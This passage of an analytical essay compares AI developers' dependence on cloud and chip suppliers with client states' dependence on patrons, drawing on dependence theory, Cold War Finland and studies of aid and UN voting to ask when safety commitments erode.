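# AI Developers' Dependence on Compute Suppliers and Their Safety Commitments, Judged by the Record of Client States

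## Clients, patrons and compute suppliers

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, get most of their computing power from a few much bigger companies, the best known of which are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the chip designer Nvidia. Several of these suppliers also own shares in the developers, sell the developers' models to their own customers and offer rival models. The developers have published safety commitments to test a model for dangerous abilities, to hold it back if the tests go badly and, in some cases, to stop building. Keeping these commitments can cost a developer money, some of which would have gone to its supplier.

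Most AI developers' safety commitments date only from 2023, so it is hard to judge from the developers' own history whether a company that depends on a compute supplier keeps them. Client states have faced a comparable problem for far longer. They rely on a stronger state for protection or fuel but formally set their own policy, and historians and political scientists have recorded what became of that policy in practice. No published study appears to have tested AI developers' safety commitments against that record.

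### Client states and their patrons

A client state is a formally sovereign state that relies on a stronger state, its patron, for security, money or essential supplies. In 1899, for example, Kuwait's ruler, Mubarak, signed a secret agreement with Britain in which he promised not to sell or lease to, or contract with, any other foreign power in return for protection (Al-Khatrash, 1970, *British political relation with Kuwait 1890-1921*). According to *Autonomy, necessity, and the small state* (Tètreault, 1991), Kuwait avoided incorporation into the Ottoman Empire, and its rulers lost control of foreign policy but gained resources that strengthened their position at home.

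Kuwait became fully independent in 1961, so the term "client state" strictly applies only to the years after that, when Kuwait still relied on Britain for defence against Iraq. Stables (1996), in *Relations between Britain and Kuwait, 1957-1963*, found that Kuwait behaved much as a client should, seeking control of its internal affairs and protection from external threats. Stables also argued that such a relationship declines as the gap in power between patron and client narrows.

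Scholars disagree about what distinguishes patrons and clients from other unequal pairs of friends. Christopher Shoemaker and John Spanier introduced the idea to the study of international relations in a 1984 book. According to Ricardo (2019), in *International Hierarchies Built Upon Gratitude as Political Power*, they treated the relationship as a negotiated solution to insecurity, mainly military insecurity. Christopher Carney, writing in 1989, also required an emotional bond, such as loyalty or gratitude. Ricardo (2020), in *‘Politics of Gratitude’*, quotes his definition of these relationships as "asymmetrical dyads marked by a strong element of affectivity".

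Sylvan and Majeski (2003), in *An Agent-Based Model of the Acquisition of U.S. Client States*, emphasize oversight. They call a state an American client when Washington considers the survival of that state's type of regime its legitimate concern and worth considerable effort, and the client's dominant politicians accept this as normal. The client must also let the patron monitor its internal affairs through military attachés, advisers and embassy staff. An alliance requires none of this. The definition is broad, and their provisional list includes Canada from 1939–40 and Britain and Sweden from 1948. They counted at least 60 American clients in all, and their later count, cited by Pashkov (2026) in *The Patron States and the Client States in International Politics*, reached 80 for 2006. Ricardo, by contrast, cites the United States and Canada as a pair that nobody can classify, because the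 field has no threshold for how much asymmetry makes a client.

The choice of definition affects which companies count as patrons. A cloud provider that only sells capacity is a patron if supply is the criterion, but Sylvan and Majeski would not count it as one, because it cannot see how the developer governs itself. A provider that also owns a large stake in the developer, or holds contractual rights over its decisions, comes closer to their definition.

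All of these definitions leave the client some independence. Sylvan and Majeski observe that clients often disagree with their patrons, and that a patron worried about a regime's survival is easier to blackmail. Farley (2010), in *Client States*, traces a stronger claim to the realist Hans Morgenthau, that clients can extort economic and military concessions by threatening to defect when the patron fears losing them to a rival. A useful term for the patron's reliance on the client is reverse dependence.

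A client can credibly threaten to defect only if it has another patron to turn to, and not every client does. But Caspersen and Gueudet (2024), in *No longer what you used to be*, found that even breakaway territories with one patron and no reliable substitute courted outside supporters, obstructed the patron's plans and appealed to sympathisers in its domestic politics. They ended up with less hierarchical relationships with their patrons. Clients in a stronger position can resist more quietly. Pashkov reports a 2025 study by D. Kim, which found that Australia, Japan and South Korea often delayed or sabotaged the practical steps needed to meet unwelcome American demands.

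### What dependence is

Kuwait clearly needed Britain more than Britain needed Kuwait. It is harder to say how much more, and what that imbalance allowed Britain to do.

The economist Albert Hirschman took up that problem in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in mind. In the late 1930s Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for a percent or two of Germany's. Hirschman argued that power in such a relationship comes from the ability to interrupt the trade. Both countries would lose if it stopped, so the government with less to lose can ask for concessions and may never have to make an explicit threat. The weaker country's loss depends on how much it gains from the trade and on how long and painful it would be to find other partners. Hirschman also observed, in a point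 relevant to companies too, that trade with a dominant partner creates groups inside the weaker country that live off it and lobby for good relations without any prompting from abroad. Economists almost entirely ignored the book when it came out, according to Barry Eichengreen, whose essay *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* credits Hirschman with inventing the field now known as geoeconomics.

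The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the idea its most general form, meant for any two people or groups. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), Emerson makes A's dependence on B rise with how much A wants the things B controls, and fall with how easily A could get them elsewhere, counting the cost of going elsewhere. Power is then the mirror image of dependence:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

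A's power over B here means the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. An observer sees this power only when A demands something that B does not want to give, so the absence of open conflict is poor evidence that B is free. Two parties who depend on each other equally still have this power, and if they need each other badly, each can exert "profound control" over the other, in Emerson's phrase.

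Emerson expected lopsided relationships to be unstable and saw four ways they could even out. A developer that depends on a cloud provider can reduce its demand for compute, find a second provider, make itself more valuable to its current provider, or join with other developers so that the provider has nobody else to sell to.

In a fifth response, which Emerson calls cost reduction, the weaker party alters its own values until the demand is no longer painful. This leaves the balance between the parties unchanged. The paper's example is a young woman of strict upbringing who revises her moral views to keep a suitor. She escapes one painful choice but remains just as exposed to the next demand. Cost reduction makes it harder to judge a developer that drops a safety rule and sincerely explains that the rule was misguided. The developer may have learned something, or it may have changed its values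 to make a demand easier to accept, and the announcement could read the same in either case.

Keohane and Nye (2012), in *Interdependence in World Politics*, distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how quickly and how badly an outside change harms a country before anyone adjusts. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after the country has changed its policies as best it can. Suppose two countries each import 35 percent of their oil. A price rise affects both alike at first, but if only one can switch to domestic energy at moderate cost, the other is far more vulnerable. The share bought from one supplier is therefore a poor measure of vulnerability by itself, though a common one. The United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but Keohane and Nye would not call it vulnerable without knowing how much substitutes would cost and how long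 they would take to obtain.

The kind of dependence that matters for the comparison with AI developers is vulnerability, which is how much a party would lose if supply stopped, even after it turned to its best alternatives. Keohane and Nye themselves extend their framework to multinational corporations. They also warn against predicting outcomes from the balance of dependence alone, because "a lot is often lost in the translation" of a bargaining advantage into an actual concession. The weaker side may care more about the issue and accept more pain, as North Vietnam did against the United States. It may also be more united than a large patron whose departments want different things.

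### Compute and its suppliers

Compute is the chips, data centres and cloud services that developers use to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips. Cloud companies install them by the tens of thousands in data centres and rent out the capacity. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. The three largest cloud providers in 2023 were Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with about 32, 22 and 11 percent of the market respectively, according to estimates in *Big AI* (2024) by van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari. Those figures cover all cloud services and are now out of date. SpaceX, for example, has since become a compute supplier too.

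A developer needs compute both to train a model and to deploy it. Training involves running vast amounts of data through the model and adjusting billions of internal numbers, which takes many chips working together for weeks or months. Once the model is deployed, every answer to every user takes fresh computation, so the bill grows with the model's popularity. Van der Vlist and colleagues make this point against the language of "open" AI, because even a freely shared model relies on somebody's infrastructure for training and operation.

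Training and deployment create different kinds of exposure. A developer that lost its training capacity would fall behind on its next model but could go on selling the current one. If it lost its deployment capacity, customers would notice within minutes. An outage at Amazon's cloud on 13 June 2023 caused similar disruption for other businesses, including the Associated Press, McDonald's and Reddit. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the outage revealed sensitivity. Vulnerability would depend on how fast a customer could move elsewhere, and for an AI developer that means finding a very large block of free capacity and often rewriting software for a different make of chip. A developer also can't stockpile rented chip time as a state stores oil or grain against an embargo, because unused hours can't be saved.

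Supply is only one of the ties between the companies. Van der Vlist and colleagues use "Big AI" for the wider entanglement, in which the same technology giants provide infrastructure, invest in young AI companies and run the online marketplaces where businesses buy AI products. One company may therefore be a developer's infrastructure supplier, shareholder, sales agent and competitor, which is a more complicated relationship than Hirschman's traders had.

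### What developers have promised

A safety commitment is a promise to limit, test, delay or withhold something dangerous. States make them in treaties and declarations. AI developers make them mostly in safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

In its first such policy, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI promised to test its models for dangerous abilities throughout development, including whenever the effective compute behind a training run had doubled. ("Effective" compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips.) OpenAI also promised to rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and to release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. The standard example of a promise to pause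 is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, in which the company promised to stop scaling up its models if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to make them safe. Both companies have since rewritten these documents.

Safety commitments strain a developer's relationship with its compute supplier to different degrees. Testing takes some chip time and a few weeks. A release condition can hold back the product whose sales pay the supplier's bills. A pause is potentially the most expensive, because compute contracts, which now run to many billions of dollars, can include a take-or-pay obligation, which requires the buyer to pay for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. A developer that stopped training under such a contract would keep paying for idle machines unless it found another use for them.

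### Three possible effects

Dependence on a supplier might lead to erosion, meaning that the developer withdraws a safety commitment, weakens it, or keeps the wording but stops applying it. The supplier earns more when the developer trains and sells more, the developer cannot easily leave, and safety commitments are among the things that slow the developer down. If Hirschman and Emerson are right, nobody at the supplier has to make a threat, because the developer's managers know they depend on the supplier and can work out for themselves which commitments have become inconvenient.

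Dependence might also have no effect. A supplier may care about being paid but not about when a developer tests its models for help with bioweapons, much as the patrons Sylvan and Majeski describe tolerate considerable disagreement as long as the client regime is safe. Or the supplier may depend on the developer enough that the developer can refuse its demands. In either case, some safety promises would still weaken because developers compete with one another and change their minds, but at about the same rate whoever owned the data centres.

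The remaining possibility is that dependence strengthens commitments. Patrons sometimes want restraint. The United States has pressed several of its clients not to acquire nuclear weapons, and a cloud company that sells a developer's model under its own name risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation, so it might insist on tests that the developer would rather skip. Kuwait's case suggests that a secure protector can also help a client resist other pressures. Similarly, a developer sure of its compute might accept a delay that a rival short of chips and cash could not. This second argument is weaker, because the developer would still have to pay for its guaranteed capacity during the delay.

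## Deciding what would count as erosion, and by which channel

AI developers revise their safety policies often, and readers can attribute almost any edit to a compute supplier's influence or to a lesson learned, depending on whether they already suspect the supplier or trust the developer. To judge fairly, a reader has to decide what would count as erosion, and what would tie it to dependence, before looking at any particular company.

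Scholars of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, have struggled with a similar problem for decades. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) observes that several generations of research mostly found partial correlations, which don't demonstrate capture. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (Moss and Carpenter) calls the weak evidence an open secret in the field. Similarly, a supplier that gains from a looser safety policy has a motive, but that doesn't show that the supplier caused the change.

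### Four forms of erosion

Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for four weeks before release. It might withdraw the promise openly, or weaken the wording, for example by replacing "four weeks" with "an appropriate period". It might also keep the wording but stop applying it, perhaps by calling its next model an update to the old one. At another developer, managers might have dropped the idea before making any promise because they expected the supplier to object.

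Comparing two dated versions of a policy is enough to spot a withdrawn commitment. Rewording is harder to judge, because many edits only clarify a policy or replace a poor test with a better one. A workable rule is that a commitment has eroded if, in some realistic situation, the old text would have made the developer test, wait or hold back and the new text would not. This applies even if the company had good reasons for the change, since those reasons bear only on why the commitment eroded.

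A developer can stop applying a promise without changing its wording, so comparing texts won't reveal the lapse. The evidence has to be an occasion when the promise should have taken effect and the developer did not act on it. A promise to pause that no model has yet triggered has not been tested, so it can't be counted as broken.

The safety promises hardest to study are those a developer never made. Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued in *Decisions and Nondecisions* that power often works by confining decisions to "safe" issues, so a researcher who studies only the decisions misses it. Research on regulatory chill has the same problem. Regulatory chill is the idea that governments hold back from regulating because they fear claims from foreign investors, who can seek compensation before an international tribunal under thousands of treaties. Tienhaara (2017) points out in *Regulatory Chill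 in a Warming World* that a researcher would need to know which rules a government would have passed without that fear. For an AI developer, the nearest substitutes for that knowledge are a draft that staff proposed and managers dropped, or a similar promise from a comparable company that doesn't rely on the same supplier, and without either, it is a guess to claim that dependence on a supplier prevented a promise.

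### Demands backed by threats

The most obvious channel is an explicit demand. The patron tells the client what it wants and what it will withhold if refused, and the client gives up the policy to avoid the loss. According to Bachrach and Baratz, this works only if the client understands the demand, regards the penalty as a real loss, would rather give up the policy than bear that loss, and believes the patron would carry out the threat.

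Most of this fits into one inequality. The client yields if

p × L > V

where p is the probability that the patron cuts supply after a refusal, L is the client's dependence, or what it would then lose even with its best alternatives, and V is the value it puts on keeping its policy.

The patron has a calculation of its own. Its threat is credible only if

G > C

where G is what the policy change is worth to the patron and C is what it would lose by cutting supply. G can include the lesson for other clients. This is a minimum condition, since the client might suffer the cut-off and still refuse to change. When C is very large, even a powerful patron may be stuck. Bachrach and Baratz cite France in the early 1960s, where Charles de Gaulle built an independent nuclear force against American wishes while relying on American protection. Washington could not withdraw that protection without disaster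 for itself, and so had little to threaten him with.

In an example with invented numbers, a supplier wants a developer to drop its four-week test. The developer values the test at $200 million, counting the lawsuits it might prevent and the staff who would resign without it. A cut-off would cost the developer $2 billion, and the developer puts the chance of one at 20 percent. The supplier would gain $300 million from faster releases and lose $250 million while it found new customers for its machines, so its threat to cut off the developer is credible.

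| Situation | Chance of cut-off (p) | Loss (L) | p × L | Value of test (V) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 20% | $2,000m | $400m | $200m | Developer drops the test |
| A second supplier has spare capacity | 20% | $600m | $120m | $200m | Developer keeps the test |
| One supplier, which would struggle to find other customers | 2% | $2,000m | $40m | $200m | Developer keeps the test |

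A second supplier reverses the answer, even though the threat is the same and the developer values testing just as much. With p at 20 percent, the developer gives way only if its loss would exceed $1 billion. In the last row, the supplier would lose $900 million by cutting supply, three times what it would gain, so the developer has good reason to think the supplier is bluffing.

The developer's own estimate of p is what matters, and it may be wrong. Tienhaara notes that officials who know little about investment law are easier to frighten because they can't recognise a bluff. V can also be high enough to outweigh a large expected loss, as it was for North Vietnam.

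These conditions show when a threat could work, but a patron may have better uses for its advantage. Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, argued against Hirschman that unequal dependence does not by itself produce political influence. A patron can use its advantage to get a better price. If it also wants a change of policy, it has to give something back, and both sides must end up better off than if they had bargained over the economic gains alone. A supplier that already charges as much as the developer will pay, and cares little about safety tests, would rather keep the money than trade some of it for a policy change. Wagner's model assumes that each side knows the other's position, but companies often don't. Still, it suggests checking whether the developer got cheaper compute or a larger allocation of chips around the time its safety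 policy changed.

The best evidence of a threat is a letter, minutes or testimony showing that the demand came before the change. Such evidence is rare. Tienhaara describes Indonesia's decision to allow open-pit mining in protected forests after investors threatened arbitration, but adds that officials seldom admit to dropping a good policy out of fear. Investors also lobby and threaten to leave while they threaten arbitration, so it is difficult to tell which pressure worked.

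### Finland and the anticipation of a patron's wishes

A client can also give way before anyone asks it to. Its officials guess what the patron would dislike and drop any plans that look risky. Cold War Finland is the best-known case, and critics in West Germany popularised the term "Finlandisation" for it. Arter (2022), in *From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation to the end of Finlandisation?*, describes Finland's approach as preventative diplomacy, in which a small state tries to stay independent by heading off a hostile reaction from a powerful neighbour.

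Finland was an unusual client because it depended more on Soviet restraint than on Soviet supplies. It had fought two wars against the Soviet Union between 1939 and 1944 and shared a 1,300-kilometre border with it. In a 1948 treaty, Finland agreed to resist any attack on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory by Germany or a German ally. The two governments also agreed to consult each other if such an attack threatened. Finnish leaders wanted above all to avoid those military consultations, which would have wrecked Finland's claim to neutrality.

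In 1958 the Soviet pressure was open. A new Finnish coalition included conservatives and Social Democrats whom Moscow distrusted, and excluded the Communist-led alliance, the largest group in parliament. The Soviet ambassador left, trade talks stalled, and in December the government resigned. Arter treats this as close to a Soviet veto. Holmila and Ahonen, in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, put more blame on President Urho Kekkonen, who disliked the coalition himself and soon replaced it with one that Moscow approved. His predecessor, Juho Kusti Paasikivi, had successfully defended a Social Democratic government against similar complaints between 1949 and 1951. Finland was hardly less exposed then, so dependence alone can't explain why only Paasikivi held out.

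On 30 October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Moscow sent a note calling for the consultations that Finland dreaded. Kekkonen met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Novosibirsk, who agreed to postpone the consultations indefinitely. Olavi Honka, Kekkonen's main opponent in the coming presidential election, withdrew from the race, although the Soviet government had not made that a condition. Hannu Rautkallio argues that Kekkonen had the note staged so that he could appear to rescue the country, while Juhani Suomi defends him, and historians still disagree. If Rautkallio is right, the apparent threat was an arrangement between a patron and a leader who wanted the same result. Even a written demand may therefore not show which channel was at work.

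Over the following years Finns increasingly censored themselves. A leading Helsinki publisher brought out Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich* in 1963, with barbed wire on the cover, but declined to publish *The Gulag Archipelago* in the 1970s. Three non-socialist parties also stayed out of government that decade for "general reasons", which was code for disapproval by Moscow or Kekkonen. From outside, self-censorship out of real fear of reprisals would look much like self-censorship for political advantage, but Arter, borrowing from Esko Salminen, calls the first passive and the second active.

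People who anticipate a patron's wishes can also misjudge them, which Bachrach and Baratz call misanticipated reactions. After the 1979 election, Finland's conservative National Coalition stayed out of government despite its best result up to then. One of the two leading figures at the Soviet embassy would apparently have accepted the party in office, though the ambassador was probably against it. Holmila and Ahonen believe that Finland rarely tested Soviet limits and that Moscow retreated when it did. Finland refused Soviet requests for closer military ties and joint exercises in 1974 and 1978, for example. But Finnish caution had some basis. Arter records that in 1970 Moscow ruled out Finnish membership of a planned Nordic economic community, despite Kekkonen's best efforts.

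Defenders of Finland's policy argue that it worked. The country kept its parliamentary democracy and market economy, signed a free-trade agreement with the European Economic Community in 1973 and joined the European Union in 1995. They also argue that no Western army would have come to Finland's aid, and that Finnish protests would not have helped the Hungarians or the Czechs. "We are satisfied with the results," President Kekkonen said in 1977. Holmila and Ahonen accept much of this for foreign policy, but call the effect on domestic politics a disaster. Parliament extended Kekkonen's term by four years without an election. Arter presents the extension as a Soviet condition for the 1973 trade agreement, while Holmila and Ahonen stress how far Finnish politicians drove such concessions themselves.

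The defence seems strongest where giving way protected something larger that Finland could have lost. It is much weaker for favours that nobody in Moscow had asked for and that mainly helped Finnish politicians against their rivals. A similar distinction would apply to a developer that gave up a minor safety promise to save a major one. The defence would hold only if the major promise survived and there was some sign that it had been in danger.

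When a client changes its policies in anticipation of a challenge, the evidence is in its internal decision-making. Van Harten and Scott, in *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*, interviewed 51 policy insiders in Canada, mostly current or former officials, and found that ministries had changed how they made decisions because of trade and investment agreements. In one province, a team of about a dozen people carried out hundreds of reviews of proposals a year. A former political adviser said the average minister would probably deny that the agreements discouraged regulation, having never seen an affected proposal, while an honest government lawyer would confirm that they did. Early lawsuits had alarmed the public, but outsiders saw less once officials began screening proposals internally. Governments with a strong political commitment to a measure could still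 go ahead despite the risk, as Ontario did when it banned the cosmetic use of pesticides in 2008.

By contrast, Tienhaara reports that most of the Canadian federal regulators Christine Côté interviewed knew little about investor lawsuits and so had little reason to anticipate them. Berge and Berger (2019), in *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*, warn that most evidence for chill comes from anecdotes and case studies, which can't show how common it is. The most useful evidence of chill at an AI developer would be a routine in which somebody checks safety proposals against the supplier's likely reaction before senior managers see them.

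### Shared interests, formal rights and fixed payments

Sometimes the client's leaders want what the patron wants. Bachrach and Baratz imagine an armed sentry who orders a soldier to halt. The soldier stops because he believes in obeying sentries, and he would have stopped even if the sentry had no gun, so the sentry has exercised no power over him. A developer whose leaders have always favoured quick releases may resemble that soldier, in which case its supplier's leverage would not explain why it releases quickly.

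Dependence can also create the common interest, or keep the people who share it in office. In the early 1990s, a coalition of warlords installed Eduard Shevardnadze as Georgia's leader, and he soon accepted Russian bases and greater Russian influence in return for help against his rivals. Savage uses the case in *Political Survival and Sovereignty in International Relations* to argue that leaders give up sovereignty to survive politically, and that they are most willing to do so where holding power brings the largest economic rewards. Bruce Moon's work on voting at the United Nations suggests that shared interests explain much of what looks like obedience among client states.

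The relevant evidence is biographical and financial. If a developer's leaders argued for fewer tests before they needed the supplier, dependence probably didn't change their minds. If they changed their views after the supplier's money made their shares valuable, or if the supplier helped them keep their jobs, dependence is a more plausible cause.

Formal rights are easier to document. Savage separates clients that defer to a patron from states that have handed over part of their authority. A European-run debt administration inside the Ottoman state at one point controlled about 27 percent of state revenue. A supplier might similarly hold a veto over a developer's spending, a seat on its board or the right to approve a release. Contracts, charters and company filings would record such rights, and meeting minutes would show whether anyone used them.

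A formal right can matter even if nobody uses it. Moscow tried to invoke the consultation clause of its treaty with Finland only once, in 1961, yet the wish to avoid such consultations shaped Finnish policy for decades. Formal rights can also protect a safety commitment, for instance by letting the supplier block a model that has failed its tests.

Fixed payments can erode a safety commitment even when the supplier demands nothing and the developer isn't guessing at its wishes. Suppose the same invented developer faces no threat, but its four-week test would delay release and permanently lose it $500 million in sales. If it rents compute by the hour, it can give up the machines it had reserved for the new model and save $350 million. The delay then costs $150 million, less than the $200 million it thinks the test is worth, so it waits. Under a take-or-pay obligation it saves nothing, so the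 delay costs the full $500 million and it releases early.

The developer could reduce that cost by finding another use for the machines, and the actual cost of a pause would depend on the terms of its contracts. Evidence of this channel would be payment schedules, internal estimates of the cost of delay, and safety policies that loosen as large payments come due. But a developer that had borrowed to build its own data centres would also have to pay for idle machines. In that case heavy fixed costs would have weakened the promise, and a developer can take on such costs without depending on a supplier.

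### How much proof to ask for

Someone who looked only for threats would find fairly little wrong with Finland in the 1970s. They would also see no problem with a developer that guessed what its supplier wanted, shared the supplier's interests, had signed away a veto or couldn't risk waiting.

Counting every policy change as erosion would overstate suppliers' influence, because all developers edit their policies and nearly all depend on somebody for compute. For example, in 1969 Finland's government overruled a power company that preferred West German or American technology and ordered Soviet reactors as part of a wider trade deal. Finland then bought its next two reactors from a Swedish company, which makes the Soviet order look less like submission. A long run of agreement does not prove that the patron is in charge either, because, as Bachrach and Baratz note, the patron may be asking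 only for what it expects the client to accept.

A reasonable standard has three parts. The change must fit one of the four forms of erosion. There must be evidence of the kind a particular channel would leave. There must also be some reason to think the developer would have kept its promise if it had depended less on the supplier, such as a comparable rival that kept a similar promise. Documents or testimony covering all three parts would establish the case. Without direct evidence of the channel, erosion through dependence is probable if the timing, the motive and the comparison with rivals all point to it, but timing alone leaves the question open.

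Claims that dependence has no effect on commitments, or that it strengthens them, need evidence as good as claims that it erodes them. A promise that survives while dependence grows is good evidence of independence only if the developer had to give something up to keep it. A supplier's public support for safety is weak evidence that dependence strengthens commitments unless the developer then tested more, or waited longer, than it otherwise would have.

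What missing evidence shows depends on the channel. If a complete contract contains no veto, the supplier has no contractual veto. But managers who guess what a supplier wants may never write the guess down, so a lack of documents can't rule out anticipation.

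## Setting expectations from studies of trade, aid and voting

Finland's history shows how much a client may concede without an explicit threat, but one case can't show how often clients do so. To find out, political scientists have mostly compared votes in the United Nations General Assembly, where every member state has one vote and takes public positions on many questions each year. If dependence makes governments obedient, the countries that rely most on a patron should vote with it most often. However, the Assembly's resolutions are not binding, so voting with a patron is usually a much smaller concession for a government than dropping a safety commitment might be for an AI developer.

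### Trade with the United States

In an early test, Richardson's *Political Compliance and U.S. Trade Dominance* (1976) measured dependence by how heavily a country's economy relied on exports to the United States, and compliance by how often the country voted with the United States in the mid-1960s. Dependent countries voted with the United States more than others did when it opposed the Soviet Union, but not when the two superpowers wholly or partly agreed. Most of the dependent countries were in Latin America and the Caribbean, which made it hard to separate the effect of trade from the effects of other things they had in common.

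If dependence drives votes, a country that becomes more dependent on another should vote with it more often. Richardson's *Foreign Policy and Economic Dependence* (1978) tested this for 1950 to 1973, measuring dependence by investment and aid as well as trade. Countries' votes did not follow yearly changes in their dependence, and after the late 1960s the dependent countries as a group no longer clearly voted with the United States.

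Richardson and Charles Kegley published another study of trade dependence over time in 1980. Moon (1985), in *Consensus or compliance?*, objected that every earlier study of this kind had relied on raw agreement scores. Such a score can fall even if the client's policy stays the same, because the Assembly debated different questions that year or the United States changed its own position.

### Compliance and consensus

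Moon also disputed the assumption that a client state that votes with its patron is obeying it. The same vote can reflect compliance, where the client votes against its own preferences to protect its trade or aid, or consensus, where its leaders share the patron's views.

To separate the two, Moon compared countries' votes between 1946 and 1975 with the American aid they received per head and with changes of leadership. If governments were bargaining, their votes should have changed as their aid did. Instead, policy changed mainly when new leaders took office, in the client or in Washington. When a country changed leaders partway through a session, Moon assigned all of that session's votes to the leader who governed for most of it. This blurs the differences between leaders, so Moon may have understated their effect.

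Dependence may still be harmful despite this finding. Moon argued that long reliance on a patron reshapes a client's politics until its leaders see the world much as the patron does, and called the result "constrained consensus". Hirschman expected a similar effect from groups whose income depends on trade with a dominant partner. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a gradual change in who runs the company and what they consider prudent, without any single identifiable concession.

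Later research complicates Moon's reading of leadership changes. Heraty and Kilby, in *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN*, describe a 2013 study by Axel Dreher and Nathan Jensen, which found that new leaders often move towards the United States on votes it considers important, and much less on others. Leaders who simply shared American views should have moved on both. The pattern better fits an account in which Washington penalises a leader who defies it and the successor tries to win back the lost aid. A new chief executive who drops an old safety promise could likewise be acting on conviction or repairing relations with a supplier.

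Dependent governments also defy their patrons, sometimes because they are dependent. In *Foreign Policy Options under Dependence*, Hey (1993) sorted dependent governments' policies into four types. Hey took compliance and consensus from Moon and counterdependence from Marshall Singer, and added compensation.

| Type | Policy | Leaders' reason | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
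| Compliance | Follows the patron | They disagree but fear losing its support | Drops a test that managers wanted to keep |
| Consensus | Follows the patron | They already agree with it | Drops a test that managers thought useless |
| Counterdependence | Defies the patron | They want to depend on it less | Keeps a test the supplier dislikes and signs up a second supplier |
| Compensation | Defies the patron | They want to placate critics of the dependence at home | Announces a strict safety promise to reassure worried staff |

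A developer may make a bold safety promise to compensate for a large deal it has just made with a supplier. This is easy to overlook because the promise can make the developer look independent. Whether it keeps the promise once worry about the deal fades is then a better test of its independence than the announcement.

Hey's evidence comes from Ecuador in the 1980s and includes interviews with the presidents of the time. Osvaldo Hurtado's government promoted a regional economic conference in 1984, when Latin American debtors were trying to get better terms from their creditors. The next year, creditors offered lower costs and longer repayment periods. Hurtado's successor, León Febres Cordero, was so close to Washington that *The Nation* called him "Reagan's Man in the Andes", yet he stayed on friendly terms with Cuba despite his finance minister's objections. In October 1985 he broke off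 relations with Nicaragua, whose left-wing government the Reagan administration was trying to bring down. The break suited Washington, but he also had a reason of his own, because Nicaragua's president, Daniel Ortega, had just called him an instrument of the United States. Ecuador's dependence on the United States would not have been enough to predict these choices.

### What American aid buys

A government can change its aid more quickly than its trade, so aid is a better test of bargaining. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) studied what happens when a country's vote suddenly becomes valuable. The UN Security Council can authorise sanctions and war. Ten of its fifteen members serve two-year terms and can't be re-elected immediately.

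Kuziemko and Werker compared each developing country's American aid during its years on the UN Security Council with its aid in other years, using records from 1946 to 2001. A seat raised aid by 59 percent on average. The increase was close to zero in the years when the council was least in the news and nearly 170 percent in the years when it was most in the news. Controlling for national income, which removes over a quarter of the data, lowers the 170 percent figure to about 110 percent. The extra aid largely disappeared after a country left the council. Countries campaign for seats years ahead and can't time their terms to match a crisis, so the extra aid probably reflected the value of their votes.

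These figures show what the patron paid but not whether the money changed any votes. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* links aid to how council members voted between 1960 and 2015. American allies that voted with the United States received more aid directly. Less friendly countries that did so received loans from the International Monetary Fund, which were easier to hide from American voters.

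The United States could also punish countries for their votes. When Yemen voted against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, the American secretary of state, James Baker, reportedly called it "the most expensive vote they ever cast". The United States then cut $70 million in aid to Yemen, according to Naked Capitalism's *Dirty Work* (2018).

General Assembly votes matter less, but far more countries cast them. *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele, 2006), a working paper published in revised form in 2008, covers 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. It measures compliance by how often a country took the same position as the United States, including matching abstentions and absences. It also divides aid by type, because a government values money it can spend freely more than money for a particular dam or school.

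General budget support and untied grants, which recipients could spend outside the United States, increased agreement. Project aid and loans had no clear effect, and the other G7 donors did not seem to buy votes. On average, one percent more programme aid, the category that includes budget support, raised agreement by only about 0.03 percent. The effect of budget support and untied grants more than doubled on votes that the State Department classed as important.

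Agreement may also attract aid, which would make aid look more persuasive than it is. Dreher and colleagues tried to correct for this by predicting American aid from Dutch, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish aid, which does not appear to reward votes. They then estimated how the predicted aid affected voting. The prediction was weak by the usual statistical standard, so their estimates deserve some caution. Kamanga (2025), in *Diplomatic Leverage and Political Signaling*, found evidence that voting with the United States helped governments secure aid among 93 developing countries.

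Earlier studies of aid and voting reached conflicting results. Kegley and Hook's *U.S. Foreign Aid and U.N. Voting* (1991) examined the Reagan administration's attempt to link aid to votes and, as Dreher and colleagues report, concluded that aid was ineffective. A 1999 study by Wang looked only at important votes, cast by 65 countries between 1984 and 1993. It found that increases in aid brought countries' voting closer to that of the United States, but the amount they already received made no clear difference. If developers behave similarly, a supplier's new offer or threatened cut may matter more than the total amount of compute it provides.

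Aid does not secure general loyalty. The Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative think tank critical of American aid policy, found that 74.7 percent of 178 aid recipients opposed the United States on most contested votes between 2021 and 2023. Even on the votes that the State Department considered important, 51.1 percent mostly opposed it.

### Trade with China

China officially attaches no political conditions to its trade, so its trading partners can be used to test whether trade brings influence without open demands. Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps studied how African and Latin American countries voted between 1992 and 2006 on UN General Assembly resolutions about human rights in particular countries. China consistently opposed these resolutions, so any increase in agreement had to come from changes in its partners' votes.

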